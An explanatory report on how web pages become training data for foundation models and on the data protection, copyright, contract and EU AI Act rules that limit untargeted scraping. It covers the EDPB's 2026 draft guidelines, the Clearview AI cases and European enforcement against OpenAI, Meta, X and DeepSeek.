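# Legal limits on untargeted data collection and what foundation models can learn

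## How web data becomes training data, and which laws apply

A foundation model is a large AI model that a developer trains on broad data and then adapts to many uses, such as answering questions, translating or writing code. ChatGPT and Claude run on foundation models. Developers who publish their training methods take most of their training text from the public web and rarely choose the sources one by one. A program follows links from page to page and copies what it finds, a practice that regulators call untargeted scraping. Data protection law, copyright, contract and a few specific bans now limit this practice in ways that vary by country.

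Following a single page shows where those laws apply. Suppose a local newspaper publishes a report on a bridge closure. The page contains the article, the reporter's name, a quotation from a named resident and that resident's photograph. A menu, a cookie notice and advertising surround this content.

### From web page to dataset

The page enters the pipeline when a crawler, a program that downloads pages and follows their links, requests it from the newspaper's server. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI run their own crawlers. Baack (2024), in *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data*, found that almost everyone else who discloses a source appears to use Common Crawl. Gil Elbaz founded this small American nonprofit in 2007 to give researchers and small companies the kind of web data that only search engines had. It publishes a new crawl about once a month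 for free. Common Crawl reported that its November 2026 crawl contained 2.2 billion pages, or 382 tebibytes of uncompressed content. The June crawl covered 40.8 million hosts (roughly, websites) and included 479 million addresses that were new to the archive, according to Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026).

The archive is large, but it is still only a sample of the web. The crawler prioritises pages close to the web's well-linked core and rarely copies an entire site, so the bridge report might not be in the archive.

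At this stage, the newspaper can tell Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, which pages it may visit. CCBot obeys robots.txt, a plain text file at the top level of a website in which the owner sets rules for crawlers. Martijn Koster devised the convention in 1994, and Koster, Illyes and colleagues later wrote it down as an internet standard in *RFC 9309*. Each group of lines names a crawler, or uses an asterisk for all crawlers, and lists the paths it may or may not fetch. If two rules conflict, the crawler follows the one with the longer, more specific path. If no rule matches, it may fetch the page. To shut out CCBot altogether, a site owner adds the two lines given in Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*, `User-agent: CCBot` and `Disallow: /`. A crawler with a different name can ignore those two lines and still comply with the standard. The file cannot block a crawler that disregards it,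 and the standard describes the rules as "not a form of access authorization", but that does not settle whether a court will enforce them.

The file also doesn't affect copies already collected. If the newspaper adds the two lines today, CCBot will stay away next month, but the copies from earlier months remain in files that Common Crawl describes as "immutable once written". *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (Tobitt, 2026) reported that a trade body for American digital publishers had sent Common Crawl a cease and desist letter demanding, among other things, that it remove members' content from existing datasets. Common Crawl had earlier agreed to remove *New York Times* material, but *The Atlantic* later reported that the material was still available. Common Crawl's director replied that nobody there had ever called removal instantaneous or complete.

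The archive stores the page's full HTML and a record of the request, and a developer has to extract the article from the HTML. Common Crawl also supplies a plain-text version, but Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024), in *The FineWeb Datasets*, found that it kept too much menu text and boilerplate. They trained small models that differed only in their data, some on the ready-made text and some on text from a dedicated extraction tool, and the models trained on the extracted text did clearly better on standard tests. Extraction removes the bridge report's menu and cookie notice and, in a text dataset, its photograph.

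Developers then discard much of what was collected. The American research institute Ai2 published its counts in *Olmo 3* (2025), which documents an open model of the same name. Ai2 started with 104 Common Crawl releases containing 252.6 billion documents. It used simple rules to remove spam and adult sites, pages that were too short or too long, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and pages not in English, which left 38.8 billion documents.

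Deduplication removed most of the rest. Exact copies made up 67% of the remaining pool, partly because Common Crawl visits the same pages repeatedly. Near-copies are harder to find, and the usual method, MinHash, estimates how much two pages overlap. In the version that Penedo and colleagues used, a program breaks each page into overlapping runs of five words, computes 112 numerical fingerprints from them and divides these into 14 groups of eight. Two pages count as duplicates if all eight fingerprints agree in at least one group. If *s* is the share of five-word runs that the two pages have in common, the chance of a match is 1 − (1 − *s*⁸)¹⁴. That is about 5% for pages that share half their runs, 77% at three quarters and almost 100% at nine tenths. Ai2 ended this stage with 9.7 billion documents.

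The choice of which copy to keep has little to do with who wrote the text. From each cluster of near-copies, Ai2 kept the most recently crawled document, and Penedo and colleagues kept a random one. If a news aggregator republished the bridge report, the remaining copy may well carry the aggregator's address. In that case, a search of the dataset for the newspaper's domain will miss it.

A small model called a classifier then scores each remaining page by how closely it resembles text the developers consider good. Ai2 sorted its pages into 24 topics and 20 quality tiers and drew more heavily on the better tiers. Its final mix contains 3.15 billion web documents, about one in eighty of those it started with. That fraction overstates how selective Ai2 was, because about 29 billion of the discarded documents were copies or near-copies. These web pages make up 76% of the mix, and the rest is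 academic papers, computer code, mathematical pages and encyclopedias.

Developers filter web text by language, length, repetition, topic and quality. The criteria Ai2 lists for its web text do not include a page's licence or terms of use. Some pipelines do address personal data. *MoganBert-TR* (2026), on a Turkish language model, describes masking personal information, and Ai2 dropped 4.9% of its separately crawled academic PDFs at a similar step.

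### Datasets made from datasets

Few developers do all of this work themselves. Baack found that they more often use or recreate filtered versions made by others. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) examined seven of the largest and most popular open pretraining datasets, all of which came from Common Crawl. *GneissWeb* (2025) describes how IBM made another dataset from FineWeb, which Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, had made from Common Crawl. *Tucano 2 Cool* (2026) reports that the developers of a Portuguese model processed mainly the 2025 crawls, because most of the ready-made datasets they had downloaded already drew on the older ones.

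A developer at the end of such a chain has never contacted the newspaper's server or read its robots.txt file, which leaves open who should act on the newspaper's refusal. In a submission to the British government, Common Crawl argued that the duty should fall on whoever trains on the data, and that archives should be free to go on collecting. The American publishers want the archive itself to stop. They add in their letter that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime", so a publisher's silence would not amount to permission. Privacy regulators divide the responsibility. In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, issued a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) for consultation. The draft treats the scraper and the developer, in principle, as each responsible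 for its own handling of personal data, so a developer could not shift responsibility for the training to the scraper.

### What training leaves in the model

Before training, a program called a tokeniser splits the text into tokens, which are often words or parts of words, and replaces each with a number. Developers measure the size of a corpus in tokens. Ai2's mix contains 5.9 trillion, and *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026) reports 20.7 trillion for a more recent model.

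Pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, repeats one exercise across the whole corpus. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Suppose the bridge report reads "the council closed the", and the model gives "bridge" a probability of 2%. The training program compares that prediction with the actual next token and adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output, so that "bridge" would get a slightly higher probability next time. For the larger version of Olmo 3, which has 32 billion parameters, pretraining and two shorter stages after it took about 47 days on up to 1,024 specialised chips.

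Training adjusts the model's parameters but does not store the page itself. Most of what the parameters encode is general, such as grammar, the usual structure of a news report, and the fact that councils can close bridges. However, the model can reproduce some passages word for word or nearly so. This is called memorisation, and the EDPB counts it as an additional risk to the people whom the data describe. Penedo and colleagues cite earlier research that links removing duplicates from training data to less memorisation. Their own dataset still contains repeats because they removed duplicates within each of the 96 monthly crawls but not across them, having found that removing them across all the crawls produced worse models.

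The facts in an article can reach a training corpus through other sources. The bridge closure probably appears in the council's own notice, in a rival newspaper, on a travel site and in a forum where drivers complain about the detour. Deduplication removes copies of a text but keeps these independent accounts, because they share few runs of five words. If the newspaper keeps its article out of the corpus, a model trained on that corpus will be less likely to reproduce the reporter's sentences, but it may still learn about the closure. If the resident's quotation appeared only in that article, the corpus won't contain it.

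### Four kinds of law

The bridge report falls under several laws at once. *From scraping to ethical sharing* (Constantin, Dietrich and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar example, a copyrighted article that contains personal information, to show that European legal regimes overlap on a single dataset. The table outlines the four kinds of law and the main European and American remedies.

| Kind of law | Whom it protects | Which acts it regulates | What a court or regulator can order |
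| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Data protection, such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | People whom the data identify | Collection, storage, training and output, wherever they involve personal data | An end to the processing, erasure, compensation, fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| Copyright | Authors and other rights holders | Copying, both at collection and in building a dataset; output that reproduces a work; training itself, to a disputed extent | Injunctions, damages, destruction of infringing copies |
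| Contract and computer-access law | Mainly the operators of websites | Access and collection; under some terms of use, later training as well | Damages and injunctions; criminal penalties for some unauthorised access |
| Specific bans, such as the EU AI Act's ban concerning facial image databases | People whose faces appear online or on surveillance footage | Selling or using AI systems that build or enlarge facial recognition databases by untargeted scraping | Withdrawal of the system from the market, fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for large companies |

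Data protection law reaches furthest along the pipeline. The EDPB applies the GDPR to extracting, cleaning, structuring and storing any data that identifies a person, directly or indirectly. This includes the resident's data, even though the resident spoke to a newspaper. Developers usually rely on legitimate interest, which permits processing without consent if the processing is necessary and people's rights do not outweigh the interest.

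Copyright law applies to the reporter's text. The United States Copyright Office, as quoted by the law firm Ropes & Gray, says the steps needed to build a training dataset from protected works "clearly implicate the right of reproduction". However, American law excuses some unlicensed copying as fair use, and EU law permits copying for automated analysis, though rights holders can opt out unless the copying is for scientific research.

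Contract matters most to sites that own little of what they publish. Reddit holds no copyright in its users' posts, so when it sued Anthropic in 2025 it relied on its user agreement and related claims. Computer-access law has been less effective against scraping public pages. When hiQ scraped public LinkedIn profiles, a US appeals court thought it unlikely that the company had broken the federal anti-hacking statute, because anyone may visit a public page. LinkedIn still won on its contract claim.

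The European ban on facial image databases is much narrower. It would apply to a company that scraped the resident's photograph to extend a facial recognition system. A developer that took the same photograph to train a general image model would fall outside the ban but still have to comply with the GDPR.

Permission under one of these laws therefore does not carry over to the others. A licence from the newspaper can settle the copyright and contract issues, but it does not change the resident's rights. The remedies also differ. A company can delete a stored copy of the article, but it cannot delete the article from a trained model in the same way, because no single parameter contains it. In a handful of cases, the US Federal Trade Commission has ordered companies to destroy models or algorithms built on unlawfully obtained data.

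What do these laws forbid, when most of them depend on exceptions and case-by-case balancing? How much does a model lose if its developer complies, given that the same facts often reach it from other sources? After training, can anyone check what a model has learned from a page, or remove it?

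## What makes data collection untargeted

European law restricts scraping more strictly when it is untargeted. But European authorities use "untargeted" in two senses, and the same crawl can be targeted in one sense and untargeted in the other.

In its draft guidelines of July 2026, the EDPB distinguishes targeted from untargeted scraping by how specific and restrictive the collection is, "and not the technical tools used", so the same crawler can do both. In targeted scraping, the operator sets criteria, which may be loose. The EDPB's examples are every address ending in europa.eu, pages in a particular language and pages on a particular topic. In untargeted scraping, the program follows every link it discovers, so a short list of starting addresses can grow until it covers a large part of the internet. The operator may then have little idea what personal data it has.

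The EU AI Act uses "untargeted" in a much narrower rule. Article 5(1)(e) bans certain AI systems that collect facial images, and the meaning of "untargeted" there depends on whether the scraper is looking for particular people.

### The ban on scraped face databases

The European Commission's *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, which date from February 2025, divide the ban into four conditions. All four must hold at once:

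1. A company or public body places an AI system on the market, puts it into service for this purpose, or uses it.
2. The purpose is to create or expand a facial recognition database.
3. The system fills the database by untargeted scraping.
4. The images come from the internet or from CCTV footage.

In this reading, a facial recognition database is any searchable collection that can match a face in a new picture to the faces it holds, even if it also has other purposes. The Commission compares untargeted scraping to a "vacuum cleaner" that takes in as much as possible without focusing on a given person or group. Obeying every robots.txt file doesn't make a scraper targeted. Searching for pictures of one wanted criminal is targeted, and so is searching for victims whom human traffickers advertise on social media. A company can't avoid the ban by scraping one group after another if it ends up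 with the same database. The ban also covers photographs that people posted themselves, because posting a picture isn't consent to its inclusion in such a database.

The ban covers faces but not voices, and it applies only where an AI system is used in the scraping. Developers may collect faces to train or test a model if nobody uses the collection to identify anyone. A search that starts from one person's photograph and looks for matches online counts as targeted, so it falls outside the ban. The ban also doesn't cover databases that existed before it took effect, unless the owner keeps expanding them the same way. The Future of Privacy Forum, in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, sees a possible gap because the ban does not seem to stop police from searching an older scraped database. However, the Forum thinks the EU's separate data protection rules for police would have much the same effect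 as the ban.

The GDPR applies alongside the ban, and the Commission considers that the GDPR offers no legal basis for building a face database by untargeted scraping.

### Four hard cases

The EDPB's examples place crawls confined to one domain in both categories, targeted and untargeted. It gives "all URLs ending in europa.eu" as an example of targeted scraping, and an instruction to follow every link within the EDPB's own website as an example of how an untargeted crawler works. The overlap makes some sense if restrictiveness is a matter of degree. Someone could look through all the pages of a town council's website, but a crawl of one large social network, also a single domain, collects data on millions of people the operator knows nothing about in advance. Under the AI Act, the number of sites is irrelevant. A system that collects every face on one website for a recognition database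 is not aimed at a particular person or group, unless the site itself defines one.

The EDPB gives collecting everything in one language as an example of targeted collection. That seems reasonable for Icelandic, but it is hard to see what the label achieves for English, because the operator would know hardly more about whose data it had collected than Common Crawl does. A crawler also usually has to download a page before it can tell what language the page is in, so a language criterion often filters material the operator has already copied.

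Most open training datasets come from a general crawl that a developer filters afterwards. The EDPB places the choice of criteria before extraction and the cleaning of data after it. Under that scheme, a general crawl remains untargeted however strict the later filters are. Ai2 kept about one in eighty of the web documents it started with, but Common Crawl had copied all of them. A narrow crawl and a filtered broad crawl could even produce the same corpus, but someone would have held more data during the broad one. Filtering still reduces the harm, and the EDPB recommends it, for example to remove telephone and social security numbers by their format. The EDPB does not specify how quickly a crawler must discard a page for the filter to count as a criterion of collection.

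The last case is a set of several billion photographs gathered from across the web to train an image generator. This collection is untargeted in the EDPB's sense, but the AI Act's ban does not cover it, just as it does not cover using the resident's photograph to train an image model. The Commission reasons that a model which generates pictures of fictitious people does not recognise real ones. But the same photographs would become a facial recognition database if someone later computed a numerical description of each face and indexed the results.

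### Clearview AI

Clearview AI, a company based in New York, uses scrapers that copy every image they find on public web pages, whether or not it shows a face. They also copy the page's address, any text beside the image and, on social media, the name and description on the profile. Software then picks out the faces. Until 2022 Clearview also kept the images without faces, though it did not use them in searches. These findings are reproduced in the Upper Tribunal's *ICO v Clearview AI Inc (Privacy International intervening)* (2025), a British appeal ruling, and are based on evidence from Clearview's general counsel.

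An algorithm converts each face into a long list of numbers called a facial vector, and similar faces get similar vectors. When a client uploads a photograph, the system returns up to 120 stored images with similar vectors and links to the pages they came from. Sample results revealed people's jobs, relationships, habits and any arrests. The database held more than 20 billion images in October 2022 and was growing by an estimated 75 million a day. Clearview now claims more than 60 billion, according to CADE's *Noyb files criminal complaint against Clearview AI over mass facial-recognition data scraping*.

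Clearview collects most of its images with an open web crawler that skips sites whose robots.txt files block search engines. It also buys images from contractors, whose scrapers each work on a single website and ignore robots.txt. Neither the crawler nor the scrapers can get past a password. The contractors' scrapers would count as targeted under the EDPB's europa.eu example, even though they, unlike the open crawler, override site owners' refusals.

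European regulators acted against Clearview under the GDPR and its British counterpart because the AI Act's ban did not yet apply. The Italian authority fined Clearview €20 million in February 2022, banned it from collecting more data and ordered it to erase what it held on people in Italy. Britain's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) fined it £7,552,800, about €9 million, in May 2022. The French authority fined it €20 million that October, and the Dutch authority fined it about €30 million in September 2024, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. CADE adds a Greek fine and puts the total at roughly €100 million, which implies that the Greek fine was about €20 million. Clearview did not contest most of these decisions and has not paid the fines.

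Clearview appealed only in Britain. It had no office there, and British clients had used the service only in a trial that ended in March 2020, after 721 searches. The case therefore depended on whether British law applied to the company. The GDPR applies to a foreign company if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the territory, but it excludes some activities of states. In 2023 a lower tribunal ruled for Clearview because its clients were foreign police and security agencies.

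The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025. It read the exclusion as covering only activities over which EU member states have kept control, so selling to the police does not bring a private company within it. It also held that automatically collecting, sorting and storing data can count as monitoring, even if nobody is watching, if the aim is to make the data available for profiling people later. A company that does no monitoring itself can still fall under the law if its processing relates to monitoring by its clients.

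The judges sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide whether the fine was justified. Before it could, Clearview obtained permission to appeal, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025). The Court of Appeal listed the case for 19 to 21 October 2026. Burt's *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (2026) reports Clearview's arguments that it does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete its data could end its business. More than four years after the fine, the parties were still arguing about jurisdiction, and no British tribunal had ruled on whether Clearview broke the law.

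The GDPR lets member states create criminal penalties for some breaches, and Austria has done so. noyb, a Vienna privacy organisation led by Max Schrems, filed a complaint with Austrian prosecutors against Clearview and its executives, who could face prison if the case succeeds. CADE notes that the risk is greatest if they travel to the EU or do business there.

American courts have had more effect, at least in Illinois. The state's Biometric Information Privacy Act allows people to claim $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one. In May 2022 Clearview settled a case that the American Civil Liberties Union brought there. The settlement permanently bars Clearview from giving private parties access to the database unless it complies with the Illinois act, and requires it to let Illinois residents opt out. Clearview also blocked searches of photographs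 with location data from Illinois, and stopped computing facial vectors for images from web addresses containing words such as "Chicago". Its customers are now government agencies and their contractors.

A wider class action, on behalf of everyone in the United States whose face is in the database, has gone less well for the plaintiffs. Clearview could not afford a large payment, so the lawyers negotiated the equivalent of a 23% stake in the company, worth about $52 million at a January 2024 valuation. Each Illinois resident would get ten shares of that sum, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one. All eight original class representatives rejected the deal, and the lead lawyers replaced them. The attorneys general of 24 states and the District of Columbia backed two objectors, according to Biometric Update's *No end in sight for Clearview's US biometric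 data privacy lawsuits*.

In July 2026 the Seventh Circuit set aside the settlement in *In re Clearview AI, Inc. Consumer Privacy Litigation* (2026) on procedural grounds, because nobody who stood to receive only one share had represented that group in the negotiations. The judges saw nothing inherently wrong with compensating victims with a stake in the company or letting the scraping continue. They called the nationwide claim speculative because Clearview had only copied photographs that were already public, and they noted that the objectors had identified no statute that its current practices clearly violate.

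The contrast between Illinois and Europe suggests that the size of a fine matters less than whether an authority can reach the company's money, staff or customers. The Seventh Circuit noted that Clearview has extended its opt-out to other American states, or left them, when a new biometric law required it. The European fines may have deterred customers there, but Clearview has continued collecting data. Privacy International, which intervened in the British case, welcomes the ruling in its article *Clearview and the long arm of the law*, but concedes that it "may not mean enough if enforcement falls flat".

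Regulators can reach most large AI developers more easily than Clearview, because those developers have offices and paying customers in Europe. A developer with neither, which scraped European pages and published its model for anyone to download, would be about as hard to reach as Clearview. The British ruling might not cover such a developer, since it concerns data that a company gathers to profile people, which is not the usual purpose of a text corpus. A regulator might instead have to show that the developer was offering a service to people in the regulator's territory.

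### Whether breadth is itself the wrong

Clearview is easy to object to because of its purpose, but it is harder to say whether untargeted collection would be wrong even if the collector planned no objectionable use of the data.

Data protection law expects collectors to judge whether they need the data they take and to inform the people it concerns. The argument against untargeted collection is that someone who copies whatever the links lead to can't do this, because they don't know what they are taking or whose data it is. The EDPB accepts much of this. It finds it "not obvious" how a developer can account for such a dataset, and says that informing the people in it is often impracticable and sometimes impossible. It adds that collection can cause harm even before any misuse, because people who believe that everything they post may be collected may start to censor themselves. On this view,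 a good purpose doesn't justify untargeted collection, since the people concerned never had the chance to learn of the purpose or object to it.

Defenders of broad collection reply that a model needs broad data to be general. The EDPB itself writes that generative models need "vast amounts of data from diverse sources", and that the duty to minimise personal data does not forbid training on large volumes. Nobody can list in advance the pages that will prove useful. In the bridge closure example, a model may learn more about informal English from the forum where drivers complain about the detour than from any page a developer would have thought to choose.

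This reply shows that a model needs writing on many subjects and in many styles. It does not show that the model needs the drivers' identities, whose collection data protection law restricts. Names and personal details run through most ordinary writing, so developers find it hard to separate them out when collecting text. The EDPB suggests that narrowing the collection criteria may be crucial to showing that the processing is necessary, which is one of the conditions for relying on legitimate interest.

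The Clearview case doesn't clearly support either side of the debate over broad collection. Its scrapers took only the image and some details about it from each page, whereas search engines and web archives often save the whole page. The result was so intrusive because Clearview turned the images into an index of people. The AI Act's ban likewise applies only when there is both untargeted scraping and a recognition database. An opponent of broad collection can answer that the breadth made the index possible, and that once someone has copied the photographs, the people in them depend entirely on that person's restraint.

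The EDPB tries to allow large-scale scraping while limiting what developers collect. It says that before scraping, a developer should exclude sites used mainly by minors, sites that by their structure contain sensitive data, sites that refuse scraping, and categories such as bank or location data that it does not need. For a general model, criteria like these still leave the rest of the web in the crawl. The EDPB does not say how many exclusions would make such a crawl targeted, and the Commission has already decided that respecting robots.txt does not make the scraping of faces targeted. A developer that followed the whole list still could not name most of the people whose data it had taken.

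## When personal data may be scraped for training

The GDPR allows a developer to copy a page that mentions someone only if the developer has one of six legal grounds. Consent, the best known of these, doesn't work for a web crawl because the developer would have to identify and contact everyone mentioned in the pages before copying them. For the bridge closure, the developer would have to find the resident whom the newspaper quoted and every driver who complained on the forum, some of them under nicknames.

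In its draft guidelines of July 2026, the EDPB concludes that consent is unlikely to be available as a legal basis. People do not consent to training by putting their data on an open page, even if the website has no robots.txt file. Other legal bases, such as performing a contract or carrying out a public task, rarely fit a private company that has no dealings with the people in its data. Developers therefore rely on legitimate interest, and people keep a right to object.

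The EDPB has published only a consultation draft of the guidelines, version 1.0, and took comments on it until 30 October 2026. IAPP's *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR* predicts that the final version will have small changes but the same structure. The final text will not bind courts, although judges may give it considerable weight.

### Interest, necessity and balance

A developer that relies on legitimate interest must meet three conditions. The first, which few developers will fail, is that the interest is lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. The EDPB accepts building a chatbot to assist users or a system to detect fraud as legitimate interests. A developer that has not decided how a general model will be used can instead describe its aim, for example as commercial or scientific.

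The second condition, necessity, is harder. The processing must serve the purpose, and it fails the condition if a less intrusive method would work equally well. The EDPB suggests a narrower crawl, synthetic (program-generated) data or pseudonymised data, in which placeholders might replace people's names. Training on the real names would be unnecessary, and therefore unlawful, if placeholders produced just as good a model, but the developer could argue that it needed the names if the model came out clearly worse. The EDPB cites no experiments on what the data contributes, although the legal answer depends partly on them.

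Under the third condition, the rights and interests of the people in the data must not outweigh the developer's interest. The EDPB gives their side more weight when the data is private, such as locations or bank details, when it concerns children, or when the crawl covers many sites. It also considers how hard it is to delete personal data from a trained model, which counts against almost every developer.

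People's reasonable expectations also matter, and a site's use of robots.txt and CAPTCHA (a test meant to let humans through and stop programs) can affect them. The EDPB contrasts two platforms. The first is open, does not prohibit scraping and warns its users that scraping may happen, so people there can expect developers to take their posts. The second uses robots.txt and CAPTCHA and states that it does not allow AI development with its users' data, so people there cannot reasonably expect developers to do so.

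Many websites block crawlers in robots.txt without telling their users. The EDPB says that a block lowers people's expectation that their data will be scraped if they are aware of it, but hardly anyone reads a site's robots.txt file. A block that users don't know about might therefore count for little in the legitimate-interests balancing test. It still matters under the separate duty to minimise personal data, which is the basis for the EDPB's advice to exclude sites that disallow scraping.

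If the balance goes against a developer, extra safeguards can tip it back, but only if they go beyond what the GDPR already requires. The EDPB's suggestions include:

- skipping pages that require a login;
- publishing an updated list of scraped sites;
- letting people object before the crawl begins;
- leaving out data that a site sends to a scraping program but not to an ordinary visitor, such as extra timestamps.

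People can object only if they know about the crawl. The GDPR normally requires a developer to inform each person, unless that is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. The EDPB would excuse a developer that gathers 20 years of forum and social media posts without direct identifiers, provided it publishes a notice on its website and takes measures such as excluding pages that identify people directly. A developer that collects two years of discussion from a closed group of 5,000 people, with their names and email addresses, would have to write to all of them. This is a little perverse, because a larger and vaguer collection carries a lighter duty to inform individuals. The EDPB partly makes up for this by counting breadth against the developer when weighing its interests against those of the people whose data it collects.

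### The voice generator and the text model

Example 6 is one of two EDPB examples that apply the whole legitimate interest test. In it, an organisation collects many publicly available voice recordings to build and sell a voice generator. It takes no additional measures to protect the recordings or to limit unlawful or malicious reuse. The EDPB says the organisation cannot rely on legitimate interest.

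The developer in Example 7, which trains a text model, "may generally" pass. It uses only freely accessible sources and only content that the people concerned have manifestly made public themselves. It leaves out works whose copyright holders have objected to text and data mining. It also limits memorisation and harmful output, helps people exercise their rights where it can identify them, and names its sources in a public privacy policy.

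Examples 6 and 7 differ in too many ways to show which difference decides the outcome. People can use a cloned voice to impersonate its owner, which is a more direct danger than most text models pose to the people in their data. But the EDPB links the failure in Example 6 to the missing safeguards, so a voice developer that adopted strong ones might pass. The examples also don't show whether a text developer with only half the safeguards in Example 7 would pass.

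Example 7 also describes a corpus that a general crawl could hardly produce. The newspaper, not the resident, published the quotation in the bridge report. News articles, obituaries, court reports and forum gossip are largely people writing about other people, and a crawler cannot identify who put a fact online first. Common Crawl's archive is much further from Example 7 than the phrase "publicly accessible sources" might suggest. A crawl that doesn't match Example 7 isn't unlawful for that reason, but the developer has to argue the balance on the crawl's own facts.

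### Sensitive data in a broad crawl

The GDPR gives stricter protection to "special categories" of data, which include data about health, political opinion, ethnic origin and sexual orientation. A developer may process such data only under one of a short list of exceptions, and also needs a legal basis such as legitimate interest.

Suppose the resident told the newspaper that the detour makes it hard to get to dialysis. The article then contains health data about a named person. A filter that removed every page with the word "dialysis" would also remove encyclopedia entries and kidney research, and a rule to skip medical sites would not exclude a local story about a bridge. Any broad crawl will collect many statements like the resident's. The prohibition has no exception for small amounts, so on a literal reading nobody could lawfully run such a crawl.

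The EDPB looks to *GC and Others* (C-136/17), a 2019 judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, for a way to limit the prohibition on processing sensitive data. Four people wanted Google to remove links to pages containing sensitive information about them from the results of searches for their names. The Court held that the prohibition applies to search engine operators, but only "within the framework of his responsibilities, powers and capabilities". A search engine therefore does not have to vet every page before indexing it, but must examine a link when the person concerned asks.

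In the EDPB's view, this reasoning can extend to scraping for AI training if four conditions hold:

1. The processing is similar to a search engine's in relevant respects.
2. The developer did not seek sensitive data, and only some residue gets through despite its precautions.
3. It is difficult or impossible to assess whether the crawl includes such data, and so to prevent its collection.
4. The developer does what is within its powers to keep the data from spreading.

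The fourth condition brings duties at every stage. Before the crawl, the developer must apply the EDPB's usual exclusions and add filters for sensitive data. After collection, it must delete sensitive data as soon as it finds any or receives a request that plausibly identifies such data. During development, it must test how well the model resists attempts to extract sensitive data and add filters to the output. Once the system is in use, it must monitor the output and tighten the filters when sensitive data gets through. In the longer term, the EDPB wants developers to consider unlearning, which means changing a model so that it behaves as if it had never learned certain data.

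Meeting the four conditions gives a developer only limited legal assurance. Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* interprets the draft to mean that processing that meets them is "not automatically unlawful".

The comparison with a search engine has an obvious weakness. A search engine directs people to pages that others have published, and the case was about what anyone could find by typing in a name. Removing the link largely fixes that problem, so the Court could let operators wait for a request. A developer copies the text and trains on it, and a later request cannot easily reverse the training. People can also search for their own names on Google, but they have no comparable way to search a training corpus. The EDPB admits that people will find it hard to exercise their rights against scrapers, and it does not say which similarities with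 a search engine it considers relevant.

Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026) makes a related criticism of the whole draft, arguing that the EDPB acknowledges the limits on what developers can know about their data and what they can undo in a model, but does not always adjust its requirements to match.

In defence of the analogy, neither a search engine nor a developer can know in advance which of several billion pages contain sensitive data, and the Court tied the operator's duty to what the operator can do. The EDPB also asks more of developers than the Court asked of Google, because developers must filter and test before anyone complains. A chatbot that will not reveal the resident's illness protects the resident much as removing a link does, which also leaves the original article online.

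This defence works better for the crawl than for the finished model. An output filter protects people only in the systems that use it. A company that publishes its model's parameters can recommend a filter, but it can't make every user keep it on.

### Enforcement against developers

Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, acted first. On 30 March 2023, ten days after a data breach at ChatGPT, it temporarily banned OpenAI from processing the data of people in Italy. It suspended the ban on 11 April and ordered changes. Within weeks OpenAI had introduced a privacy notice, an opt-out from training and an age check, according to Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026).

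The Garante fined OpenAI €15 million in a decision dated 2 November 2024. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With First AI GDPR Fine by Italian Privacy Body* (2024) reported it as the first GDPR fine on generative AI. The Garante found, among other breaches, that OpenAI had started training its models without first identifying a legal basis for doing so. It also ordered OpenAI to run a six-month information campaign in the Italian media.

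The Tribunale di Roma (2026), the court of first instance in Rome, annulled the whole decision on 18 March 2026 because the Garante was the wrong authority. Under the GDPR's "one-stop shop", a company with an establishment in an EU country answers mainly to that country's regulator. OpenAI had no EU establishment when it launched ChatGPT. The Irish regulator recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary on 15 February 2024, three weeks after the Garante opened the penalty proceedings and almost nine months before the Garante imposed the fine.

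The Garante argued that it could still punish infringements that had ended by that date, and it had passed the continuing ones to Ireland. The judge disagreed, holding that the case belonged to whichever authority had jurisdiction when the final decision was made, so all of it should have moved to Ireland. The judge relied on a 2019 EDPB opinion, which the ruling describes as soft law but an authoritative guide. Because the judge accepted the first of OpenAI's ten objections, he or she did not rule on the other nine, one of which concerned the legal basis for training.

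The ruling may have left no regulator able to act on conduct that ended before OpenAI had an Irish establishment. According to *Establish, Then Escape?*, the court never explained how the Irish regulator could have power over such conduct. The article's example of the danger is the Chinese company DeepSeek, which about a dozen European authorities are investigating in parallel because it has no EU establishment. If DeepSeek set one up shortly before the first fine, all of those cases could collapse.

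Italy's restrictions on DeepSeek have lasted longer than its fine on OpenAI. In 2025 the Garante restricted how two Chinese companies behind DeepSeek process Italian users' data (Garante Privacy, 2026), and the Cross-Border Data Forum described the ban as still in place in March 2026. At that time the Garante could still appeal against the Rome judgment, and no other European authority had published a final decision on ChatGPT's launch.

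Ireland's Data Protection Commission has changed more through negotiation. In June 2024 it persuaded Meta to pause its plan to train language models on public posts by adults on Facebook and Instagram. Meta resumed in May 2025 with clearer notices, a better objection form, output filters and measures to remove identifying details. In August 2024 the Commission asked the Irish High Court for an urgent order to stop X from using Europeans' public posts to train Grok, the chatbot of its sister company xAI. Cross-Border Data Forum says this was the first time a lead authority had used such powers against AI. The case ended in September 2024, after X permanently undertook not to train Grok on posts it had processed between May and August of that year. In April 2025 the Commission opened a formal inquiry into the use of public posts to train Grok.

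On 23 May 2025, days before Meta was due to start training, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a German consumer organisation's request for an urgent injunction to stop it. The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest. The posts were already open to search engines, users could object or make them private, and Meta had taken steps to remove direct identifiers. For sensitive data about third parties, the court drew on *GC and Others* and held that the prohibition takes effect when the person concerned asks for removal. The EDPB's draft, from more than a year later, is stricter because it requires precautions before any request. The Cologne decision came in summary proceedings, so it does not settle the law for other courts.

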